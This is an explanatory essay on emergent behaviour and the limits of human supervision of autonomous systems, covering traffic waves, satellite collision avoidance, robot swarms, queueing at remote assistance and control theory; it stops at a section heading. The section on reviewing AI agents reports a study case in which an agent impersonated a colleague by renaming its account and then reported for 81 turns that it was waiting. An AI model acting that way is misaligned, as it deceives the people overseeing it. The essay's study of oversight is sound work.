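# Emergent Behaviour and the Limits of Human Control in Complex Autonomous Systems

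## What do control, emergence and self-direction mean?

A complex autonomous system is a machine, or more often a collection of machines, that acts without a person directing each step. Its parts influence one another so strongly that nobody can infer the behaviour of the whole from the design of a single part. Examples include driverless cars in traffic, power grids, satellite constellations, trading programs on a stock exchange, and groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little instruction). Engineers, philosophers and computer scientists have studied such systems, and they sometimes use the same words differently.

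A recurring argument across the fields is that some systems exceed what people can supervise, and that such systems need emergent behaviour and must direct some of their own activity. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no designer wrote into any one of them. By the same argument, people can assure emergent and self-directed behaviour only in part, because the evidence that it will be acceptable is never complete.

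The computer scientist Fromm argues in *Ten Questions about Emergence* that large computing systems need self-organisation because their components may be too small, too numerous, too unpredictable or too remote for anyone to manage by hand, and that the resulting systems are hard to predict and control. Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues describe an example in *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*. It is a NASA mission concept that would send 1,000 spacecraft of about one kilogram each into the asteroid belt, where the planners expect to lose 60 to 70 percent of them. On many missions of this kind, a signal takes more than 40 minutes to travel to Earth and back, so the spacecraft have to respond to problems without waiting for instructions. Rouff and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully predict the emergent behaviour of a swarm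 that learns and repairs itself, and that testing it would take a prohibitive amount of work.

Because of the signal delay, the spacecraft have to make decisions themselves, but those decisions don't have to be emergent. In the plan, some of the spacecraft, called rulers, coordinate the others. How much of the argument is correct depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

### Control

Most engineered control relies on a feedback loop, such as the simple one in a household thermostat. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and a switch turns on the heating if the reading is below the temperature someone has chosen. The room warms up, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats. Because each new reading reflects the effect of the last action, the thermostat can make up for an open window without any information about windows.

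Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide the loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and build a general definition of control around it. Being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states, such as any temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. The definition excludes someone who wishes for the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and someone who succeeds only by luck. The system must also have requisite variety, which is roughly a wide enough range of responses to handle the disturbances it meets.

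Chin and colleagues distinguish whoever sets the goals from the system that pursues them. On their account, a household controls the room temperature, and the thermostat is only the means, because it cannot set a goal. They also point out that control exists at different levels. The household doesn't decide the exact minute at which the boiler fires, but it loses nothing it cares about. So a person can stop steering a machine's every action and still be in control, provided that they can still set the goals and the machine reliably reaches them. This definition is broad enough to cover teachers and governments as well as boilers, but its breadth leaves it somewhat vague, because it puts no number on "reliably".

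### Emergence

A traffic jam is probably the most familiar case of emergence. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments with more than 20 vehicles on a circular track. Stop-and-go waves appeared consistently, even though there was no bottleneck and nobody changed lanes. No driver holds a perfectly steady speed. When one slows a little, the driver behind brakes slightly harder to keep a safe distance, and above a critical density of cars the braking grows as it passes backwards until somebody stops. The jam then moves backwards, although every driver in it is trying to go forwards, and it persists as cars leave at the front and others join at the back.

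Philosophers distinguish kinds of emergence by whether someone who knew everything about the cars and drivers could have worked out the jam beforehand. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines a more modest kind. A state of a whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the external conditions and the rule by which the system's parts change state, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result. For a closed, deterministic system, the external conditions are simply the starting state.

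Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. The only rule is that a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives only if two or three were. Yet the only known way to tell whether one pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, will grow for ever is to let it run. The pattern settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

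The traffic jam is weakly emergent in much the same way. Given a rule for how drivers react and their starting positions and speeds, a computer can simulate the traffic step by step until the jam appears. For simple models of driving, mathematicians can calculate on paper the density at which smooth flow breaks down, but they use simulation to find where the wave will start and which cars it will catch. It therefore seems best to treat weak emergence as a matter of degree, and Bedau allows for stricter and looser versions.

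Chalmers uses "weak" differently, for phenomena that are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. This makes emergence depend on the observer, since a traffic engineer who has watched a thousand jams is no longer surprised by them. Bedau's definition avoids this problem, because even a calculator of unlimited speed would still have to simulate the system to find out what it does. Some philosophers object that a definition based on derivability can only concern human knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* answers them with a metaphysical reading of Bedau's idea. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because if running a fleet, or a simulation of it, is the only way to find out what it does, the work and the cost are the same on either reading.

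They can also do without strong emergence. Chalmers explains that strongly emergent phenomena would require new fundamental laws of nature, and he finds only one clear case, consciousness. Bedau considers strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and finds no thriving research programme that uses it. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, is more sympathetic and defends a strongly emergent form of free will, but regards at least some complex systems as plausibly emergent in a weak sense that is compatible with a purely physical world. None of this suggests that explaining a power grid would require new laws of physics. Weak emergence is enough to cause difficulty, because even an engineer with complete knowledge of every part has no shortcut to predicting the behaviour of the whole. The engineer can still learn from repeated simulation. Bedau notes that by watching many random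 starting patterns in the Game of Life, one can measure how often a moving shape called the glider appears and state the result as a small law of probability. An engineer can likewise run a simulated fleet ten thousand times to measure how often jams occur.

Emergence can reduce an operator's control over a system. *What Makes a System Complex?* (Cotsaftis, 2007) compares three influences on each part of a system: its own free motion, outside sources, and the other parts. While outside sources dominate, an operator can steer N parts through N separate inputs, and Cotsaftis calls the system complicated. Once the parts act on one another more strongly than the operator acts on them, the system becomes complex, and the operator has fewer usable inputs than the system has parts. If n of the N parts have passed that point, the ratio n/N measures how much outside control has been lost. This is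 a general sketch, not a measured law. It also leaves open how much an operator can do with the remaining inputs, though on the circular track they were enough to do a great deal.

### Intended and unintended emergence

In the 2017 experiments, the researchers damped the waves by controlling the speed of one vehicle in the ring. They concluded that automated control of fewer than 5 percent of vehicles might be enough to manage traffic flow. The smooth traffic was emergent, but the researchers produced it deliberately by changing how one part behaved. It lasted only as long as the intervention. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the wave reappeared when the automated car went back to human driving at the end of a ring-road experiment. A closed ring is an easy setting, but Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues later tried the idea on Interstate 24 in the Nashville area. Their paper,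 *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), reports that a single vehicle driving differently in one of four lanes reduced the swings in speed around it.

Unintended emergence is any other behaviour that the interactions produce. Chalmers gives the example of an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. Unintended emergence can also be harmful. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, lists telephone and power blackouts among his examples, and warns that a system can misbehave even when its components and required properties have been verified. This can happen because verification covers only the properties that someone thought to specify.

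Whether emergent behaviour is wanted or unwanted depends on the designer's aims, not the mechanism that produces it. The same rule, such as "move towards streets with many orders", can spread delivery robots sensibly over a city on most days and pile them up outside a stadium on match day. Fromm regards choosing local rules that produce a desired global behaviour as the central open problem of the field.

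### Automation, autonomy, self-organisation and self-direction

Delivery robots also help distinguish four terms that people often confuse. Suppose a company's robots follow fixed routes along the pavement, stop when a sensor detects an obstacle, and move on when the way is clear. This is automation. It includes a feedback loop, but a robot that meets scaffolding across the pavement will wait until it is gone, even if that takes a week.

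*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), reserves "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or anticipated. If the company now fits its robots with a trained vision system, a robot can tell that the scaffolding will stay in place and choose whether to wait, go round or turn back. The robots have then become autonomous, but they do not organise themselves, because a computer at the depot still assigns every parcel and district.

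Now the company switches off the depot computer. Robots within radio range of each other trade parcels according to a fixed rule, and each one drifts away from crowded streets. After about an hour, the fleet has divided the city into districts that nobody planned. This is self-organisation, order that arises among parts through local interaction and without a central director. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, stress that such a system may still take in data from outside, as long as the data are not control instructions. The fleet can therefore receive customers' orders and still count as self-organising, but a command to send ten robots north would be control. The fleet is still not choosing any goals, because the trading rule prescribes what each robot does.

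Self-directed behaviour begins when a system chooses its own intermediate goals or methods, not just when to carry out prescribed actions. If the company tells the fleet to cut delivery times, and its planning software responds by stockpiling drinks in a car park near the stadium the night before a match, the software has set an intermediate goal that no person gave it. The boundary with autonomy is blurred, since going round the scaffolding is already a small choice of method. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on how much of the path from goal to action people specified beforehand.

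Showing that a system has one of the properties of self-direction, self-organisation and emergence does not show that it has the others. A single planning program at the depot could order the stockpiling, which would be self-direction without self-organisation. Emergence can also occur without self-organisation. De Wolf and Holvoet give the example of the volume of a gas, which arises from interactions between particles although the gas does not become more ordered. Similarly, robots in the fleet may jam at a crossing even under strict central dispatch. Conversely, if every robot carries a map of the ideal districts and negotiates with its neighbours until their arrangement matches the map, the fleet organises itself, but the pattern is not emergent because the designers put it into each robot.

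### Assurance and benign behaviour

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated setting. Dstl distinguishes it from a guarantee. The evidence comes partly from how engineers built the system and partly from tests of the finished product, and it should include serious attempts to make the system fail. According to the guide, an assessor who finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough. Dstl also notes that the ability to respond to the unexpected makes autonomous systems both valuable and hard to assure.

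People usually want assurance that a system will be benign, meaning that its behaviour will stay within stated limits on harm, even in situations nobody planned for. Without stated limits, "benign" is nearly useless as a requirement. A robot that never leaves the depot injures no one, and neither does one that stops on a kerb ramp, but the second keeps a wheelchair user in the road. Somebody has to decide which harms count and how much of each is tolerable. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, found that the tolerable level of remaining risk was hard to define for automated lane-keeping in cars.

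The claim also needs a setting, because evidence from dry pavements in July is a poor guide to behaviour on ice in January. It can still cover unplanned situations, because its limits apply to outcomes. An assessor can state the setting as "pavements in this city, in dry weather" without listing everything that might happen there, and the fleet must stay within the limits even when a child tries to ride on a robot. Burton and colleagues draw a related contrast between robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, and resilience, which concerns events nobody could foresee, and benign behaviour requires both.

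Lastly, the claim needs a time span and a number of machines. Dstl observes that exposure to risk grows with both. Suppose a robot works ten hours a day and causes, on average, one serious injury per million hours of operation. Over a year, a single robot runs for 3,650 hours and has about a 0.4 percent chance of seriously injuring someone. A fleet of 1,000 such robots runs for 3.65 million hours and has about a 97 percent chance of causing at least one serious injury, even though each robot is as safe as before. Whether the fleet is benign depends on whether the limit was "no serious injuries this year" or "no more than five". The calculation assumes that injuries occur independently and at a constant rate, which is hard to take for granted when the robots interact with one another and learn during operation.

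## When does a system outrun the people who supervise it?

In supervisory control, people set goals, watch automated controllers and step in when needed. This can fail when a machine acts before anyone could read the alert, or when each machine leaves time for a decision but there are too many machines to supervise. It can also fail when distance delays or blocks signals. Even with enough time and a working connection, people may be unable to tell from what they see whether an action is right, because the system is too intricate.

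These causes need different remedies. An employer can hire more supervisors when there are too many machines to watch, but hiring won't shorten the time a radio signal takes to reach the asteroid belt. Slowing a machine down gives people more time, but that helps little if they don't understand what it is doing.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up, and most of that time usually goes on thinking, not on pressing buttons. Each robot therefore takes up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the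 person's attention, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of instruction. It uses a tenth of the supervisor's attention, so one person can supervise ten such robots, a fan-out of 9/1 + 1 = 10. The "plus one" is the robot receiving instructions while the other nine work. If a better screen halves the instruction time to 30 seconds, fan-out rises to 19.

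Neglect time and interaction time are not independent, as Olsen and Goodrich point out. A designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, though this is rarely desirable. A robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the orders could use up all the time saved. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the supervisor has more to remember about each one.

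A fan-out of ten is also optimistic because it leaves the supervisor no idle time and assumes that the robots need help strictly in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. With an average wait of two minutes, the warehouse figure falls to 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4. In their drone simulation, including waiting time reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and the main source of delay was operators failing to notice that a drone needed help. They also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that threshold alone, the warehouse supervisor should have no more than seven robots.

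### What happens when many machines ask for help at once?

Waiting times rise steeply as a supervisor gets busier. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random and one person answers them, taking a minute on average but sometimes more or less. If that person is busy for a fraction b of the time, the average wait is b/(1 − b) minutes. The wait is one minute when the person is busy half the time, a little over two minutes at 70 percent, and nine minutes at 90 percent.

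The queue keeps growing when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If each of 1,000 driverless cars asks for help once in every 200 minutes of driving, the company receives five requests a minute. Ten staff who each answer one request a minute can handle twice that number. Suppose a citywide disturbance then makes the cars ask four times as often. Twenty requests arrive each minute, the staff answer ten, and after ten minutes about 100 cars are waiting. The last in line will wait ten minutes for an answer. Even if the disturbance ends at that moment, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the queue, because ordinary requests keep coming in.

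If the disturbance lasts for hours, the queue levels off only when about half the fleet has stopped, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Each stopped car then waits about 50 minutes. To handle the surge with staff less than 70 percent busy, the company would need 29 people on duty, who would have work for about 17 percent of an ordinary day.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask a person to confirm its choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company says that a spike in these requests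 created a backlog, and that delayed replies in some cases added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo suspended the service in the area, told the cars to pull over, and returned them to its depots in groups.

Waymo gives no figures for the requests, the staff or the delays, so nobody can check its account against a queueing model. Its description is consistent with staff receiving too many requests, rather than requests that were hard to answer. A person can probably decide in seconds whether a car should cross a junction, and the cars had already handled thousands of such junctions. The fan-out formula fails here because it treats the machines' needs as independent, and a power cut makes many cars need help at the same time. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, also noted that some of the taxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.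 That is hard to do with a remote assistance system that deals with each car separately.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its remedy is to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. This is cheaper than keeping a large staff in reserve, but it moves some judgement from people to software. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argues that regulators should now demand proof that such services can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut the cars off from remote staff as well as disable the traffic lights.

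### Could people approve every Starlink manoeuvre?

Starlink, SpaceX's network of more than 10,000 internet satellites, avoids this kind of queue because its satellites manoeuvre without waiting for human approval. In a status report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) counted 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or one every 76 seconds on average. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that this was nearly 60,000 more than in the previous half-year. The number of manoeuvres can grow faster than the fleet, because doubling the satellites in one band of altitudes roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could collide.

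Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, a 2023 paper with several SpaceX co-authors, describe how a manoeuvre comes about:

1. Every eight hours, a US Space Force squadron compares the predicted paths of the satellites with its catalogue of objects in orbit. It issues a message about each object that will pass through a large zone around a satellite, and the satellites receive this information.
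2. About every ten minutes, software on each satellite recalculates where the satellite is and where it will be over the next 48 hours, and checks that path against the messages.
3. If the risk is too high, the software alters the path and checks again, until it finds one that is safe enough.
4. The satellite sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity and carries it out, typically within about five hours of settling it.

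According to SpaceX, a satellite moves when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. The company also uses criteria based on how close the objects will pass.

People chose those thresholds, which largely determined how many manoeuvres there would be. People also decide in advance which operator gives way. Under an agreement that Hejduk and colleagues describe, SpaceX takes responsibility for avoiding NASA's satellites, while NASA announces its own manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to the plan. SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the half-year. It also decides when to take ageing satellites out of orbit. The company told the FCC, in a filing quoted by the news site Tesmanian, that people remain in an oversight role and are always on call to answer other operators.

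*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs before they cause harm, from systemic oversight, in which people use the results of many cases to adjust the system. Starlink's staff mostly do systemic oversight. This arrangement depends on other satellite operators being predictable. Hejduk and colleagues warn that if two networks both replan within hours, neither operator can share its plans with the other in time, and two satellites could manoeuvre into each other's path. In response, NASA and SpaceX designed a faster exchange of plans, with rules for who moves.

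Real-time approval is plausible. The German Aerospace Center's *Collision avoidance* notes that many satellite operators keep analysts on call around the clock to make the final decision on a manoeuvre. The table estimates how many people Starlink would need for this, assuming that approvers are busy 70 percent of the time and that the company employs five people for every post it staffs day and night.

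| Time per approval | Work per day | People on duty | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 190 hours | 12 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 570 hours | 34 | 170 |
| 1 hour | 1,140 hours | 68 | 340 |

The company would need more analysts than this because manoeuvres do not arrive evenly, but one that runs 10,000 satellites could hire a few hundred. The main obstacle to having people approve each manoeuvre is therefore cost. Doing all the checking by hand would be much harder, because checking each of 10,000 satellites every ten minutes means about 1.4 million checks a day.

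Delay matters in some cases. SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which describes its newer tracking system, reports that in late 2025 another operator's satellite was expected to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning, reducing the expected distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour of the detection. SpaceX argues that the outcome might have been worse if observations had been less frequent, screening slower, or human approval necessary. The first two points are persuasive, since a message that arrives every eight hours could have come too late. The third is weaker because a ten-minute approval would still have left about four hours, though it would hold if an operator's only analyst were asleep.

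It is also unclear how much an approver would add. An event that just meets SpaceX's threshold has about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of ending in a collision. If every event carried that risk, the approvers together would come across one real collision in about eight years. Many events are riskier than that, but approvers would still almost always agree with the software. SpaceX also lists 22 occasions in the half-year when a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them the prediction for the other object was poor or late, and in the other three an outage at the US tracking service delayed the warning. An approver with the same data would have been no better informed, although calling the other operator might have helped once or twice.

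Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor whom Pultarova interviewed, sees a collision risk that neither software nor staff would remove. Each manoeuvre still leaves about a one-in-a-million chance of collision, and Lewis expects Starlink to pass a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres is about 63 percent. Approving each manoeuvre individually would not reduce that probability, but regulators could reduce it by limiting how many satellites share an altitude. Lewis recommends keeping the networks apart.

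### Can one person direct a hundred robots?

Robots searching a town are a better test of human supervision than Starlink's satellites, because the satellites have a fairly uniform task while the robots need new instructions as they discover things. The studies that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed in 2008 found that one operator could control between 1 and 12 drones in simulation, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles.

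*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on much larger groups. Its evidence comes from the last field exercise of the OFFSET programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in November 2021. A single "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset sent drones and ground vehicles through a mock town to gather information and secure targets. The main shifts used roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

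The commander assigned tactics to the vehicles instead of steering them. Julie Adams told Oregon State University that nobody could drive so many vehicles individually, and compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. For example, the commander might order a survey of a building. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, and each vehicle planned its own route. The fan-out formula still works if it is applied to tactics instead of robots, because each order needs the commander's attention only once, however many vehicles carry it out.

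Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these readings into a workload score, with 60 out of 100 as the threshold for overload. Of 12,181 scores, 377 (about 3 percent) reached it. The longest continuous overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, on a day when distinguished visitors watched the first 35 minutes and the team tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving. In those first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the scores showed overload, compared with less than 5 percent afterwards. Part of the difference came from the commander's own choices. Vehicles often blocked one another at launch, and the commander normally waited for them to clear the blockage but stepped in early that day.

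Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes, but their evidence comes from two people who had helped to build the system and had used it for years. Colleagues helped them by changing batteries, watching for hazards and reviving vehicles that the exercise had "neutralised". The task was largely visual, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model. They also did not vary the number of robots systematically to find where performance began to fall, so the study gives no value for fan-out. The result does suggest that a limit of a dozen comes from supervising robots one at a time. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, in which one operator commanded more than 150 vehicles.

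### How well do people review the work of AI agents?

A swarm commander can see on a map whether the drones have reached a building, but someone supervising an AI agent often has to read what it did to know whether it did the right thing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on this task and conclude that current agent systems wear down the abilities that oversight requires. To judge one step properly, a reviewer may have to follow the agent's reasoning, its plan, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and its messages to other agents, all of which appear faster than most people can read. The reviewer is usually also the user, who wants the job finished. People who approve many requests in a row stop paying close attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming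 that code is correct because it passes its tests.

Inattention can make fan-out look better than it is. If an agent works for two minutes between requests and a careful review takes one minute, a person can supervise three agents. If the same person approves each request after five seconds, the formula gives 25. Olsen and Goodrich's definition rules this out because an interaction has to restore performance to an acceptable level, but a manager who only timed the approvals would see an improvement.

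Even careful reviewers may miss an error that looks harmless when it is made. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the origin of failure in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18 percent of the way through the run and became visible only after another 67 percent. In a run of 33 steps, the median length for one of the groups they studied, that would mean an error at about step 6 that surfaced some 22 steps later. A reviewer who stepped in at the first visible sign of trouble would do so after most of the run was over.

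Wang and colleagues found that evidence against the error was available earlier in 72 percent of the runs, but in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, and a person who checked only the latest turn would have seen only that report.

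This study's sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents go wrong. An AI model rather than a human panel annotated the records, so the study also cannot show how many errors human reviewers would catch. It does suggest that approving steps one at a time is a poor way to find errors that develop across many steps. The researchers left out seven records of more than 200,000 characters because, they said, neither a person nor a model reads that much in one pass. Someone who supervises long-running agents may face several records of that length a day.

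The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave an older explanation for the loss of attention in her 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise their skills and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. Simulation results from Cummings and Mitchell are consistent with this. In a highly automated arrangement, drones needed the operator only for exceptions, which should have removed most of the queueing, but delays in noticing that a drone needed help still reduced the estimated capacity by 36 percent.

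Asking reviewers for approval less often is the obvious remedy for approval fatigue and gives them more time for each request, but Bainbridge's argument implies that it also leaves them with less practice and a vaguer idea of what the agent has been doing. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose that developers build in pauses at important decisions, and that employers rotate reviewers and give them regular work that keeps up their skills. These measures take up working time, so each person can supervise fewer agents.

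## What must a supervisor be able to do, according to control theory?

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a system within limits while something disturbs it. It applies to any regulator, meaning any part of the system, human or machine, that acts to hold chosen quantities within those limits. Swarm commanders, remote assistants and people who review AI agents are all regulators. They need enough different responses, enough information to choose among them, and a delay short enough that the chosen response is still appropriate when it takes effect. The theory sets minimum requirements for all three. These requirements are often lower than the people who cite them suppose, and some disappear when engineers redesign the system.

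### How many responses does a supervisor need?

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), linked a regulator's success to its variety, the number of distinguishable responses it has. He derived his law of requisite variety by counting the entries in a table.

Suppose gusts push a delivery drone off its path by a whole number of metres, up to four either way, so that there are nine possible drifts. The operator sees the drift and can give one of three commands. The table shows where the drone ends up for each drift and command. Negative numbers are positions left of the path, and the best choice for each drift is in bold.

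| Drift | Move 3 m left | Stay | Move 3 m right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7 | −4 | **−1** |
| −3 | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| −2 | −5 | −2 | **+1** |
| −1 | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 0 | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| +1 | −2 | **+1** | +4 |
| +2 | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
| +3 | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| +4 | **+1** | +4 | +7 |

The operator can keep the drone within a metre of its path, but cannot reduce the number of final positions below three. No position appears twice in the same column, so each command can bring at most one drift to a given position. The three commands together can therefore bring at most three drifts there, and nine drifts need at least 9/3 = 3 positions. In general, if no outcome repeats within a column, a regulator with c responses to r disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below r/c. Better equipment can change this limit only if it changes the table.

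The condition on the columns means that if the operator always gave the same command, each different wind would leave the drone in a different position. Many systems do not meet this condition, because different disturbances can have the same effect. If a heavier drone drifted equally far in three different gusts, each position could appear three times in a column, and the minimum would fall from three outcomes to one. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of cybernetics, treats this as buffering and subtracts it in the formula. A tortoise's shell is also a buffer, since it makes most bites harmless without any response from the tortoise.

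The minimum number of commands also depends on which outcomes matter. If the customer only cares whether the parcel lands within a metre of the path, all three positions count as success, and three commands give complete control. If four metres is close enough, the operator needs no commands.

Variety is easier to handle in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the count. The drifts have 3.17 bits of variety and the commands 1.58, which leaves at least 1.58 bits in the outcome. When some gusts are more common than others, entropy takes the place of the count. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits and is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The condition on the columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), and the law follows in one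 line:

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

The first two expressions are equal because both give the joint uncertainty of D and R. The last step holds because knowing the response can only reduce the uncertainty about the outcome. Rearranging gives:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The bracketed term is the part of the response's variety that depends on the disturbance. It is zero for an operator who presses buttons at random, however many buttons there are.

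Ashby also stressed that the difficulty comes from the variety of the disturbances, not the size of the system. If each of 1,000 driverless cars might or might not need help, independently of the rest, the fleet would have 1,000 bits of variety. In a power cut, many cars need help with the same thing at once. This overwhelms staff who answer cars one by one, but a supervisor who can address the whole fleet has a smaller task, because one instruction might deal with the shared problem.

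### How much must the supervisor find out?

An operator who cannot see the drift has the same three commands but no way to choose between them. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, put a limit on what observation can add. Open-loop control means acting without looking at the system's current state, and closed-loop control means looking first. If X is the state of the system and C the state of the controller, the reductions in entropy that the two can achieve obey:

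ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The last term is the mutual information, the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit lets the controller reduce the system's entropy by at most one additional bit.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, such as a switch that is either on or off. If both states are equally likely and the controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone, acting without looking leaves both states equally likely. Looking once supplies one bit of information, which is enough for the controller to make sure the switch is off. If the controller also has a command that turns the switch off whatever its position, it doesn't need to look. For the same reason, someone who can restart a crashed program from a clean copy doesn't need to know why it crashed. Touchette and Lloyd also prove that, without observation, choosing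 at random among several actions never does better than the best single action.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by the same pair, defines the open-loop term as the largest entropy reduction possible without feedback across all starting distributions. It uses the maximum because what the controller learns may narrow the possibilities to some from which a blind action works unusually well. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control. A drone that always lands on the same wrong roof, for example, has no uncertainty in its outcome but still misses its target.

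The law of requisite variety concerns the number of responses to a single disturbance, but most supervision goes on for hours. Chin and colleagues count how often a system can intervene as part of requisite variety. Frequency matters most in an unstable system, where small deviations grow by themselves. Suppose a deviation is multiplied by a at every step, and the controller knows it only to within an interval of width L. After one step, the interval is |a|L wide. A message of R bits can pick out one of 2^R equal pieces of that interval, so the uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than |a|.

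The data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved in the early 2000s, extends this to linear systems with many modes, or independent patterns of motion. To stabilise such a system, the controller must receive more bits per step than the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes, where λ is the factor by which each step multiplies a mode.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries roughly one bit. Suppose a factory has 30 independent processes, and a deviation in any of them doubles every two seconds. Stabilising each process takes more than one bit every two seconds, so all 30 need more than 15 bits per second. One person could stabilise fewer than 20 of them, while two people who divided them equally would have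 capacity to spare.

If the deviations doubled only once a minute, the same calculation would allow one person to supervise almost 600 processes. Researchers found a fan-out of only a dozen or less for people who supervised drones one by one. The data rate is therefore a minimum, often well below what supervision requires. Something else must limit people much earlier, such as failing to notice a problem or taking a long time to work out what to do.

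The figure of 10 bits per second is not a firm limit either. When a metre-long stick on a fingertip starts to fall, its lean doubles about every 0.18 seconds. By the theorem, balancing it requires about 5.5 bits per second in each of two directions, or 11 in total, yet people learn to do it. The 10-bit estimate probably describes deliberate choices better than practised reflexes.

### What does delay cost?

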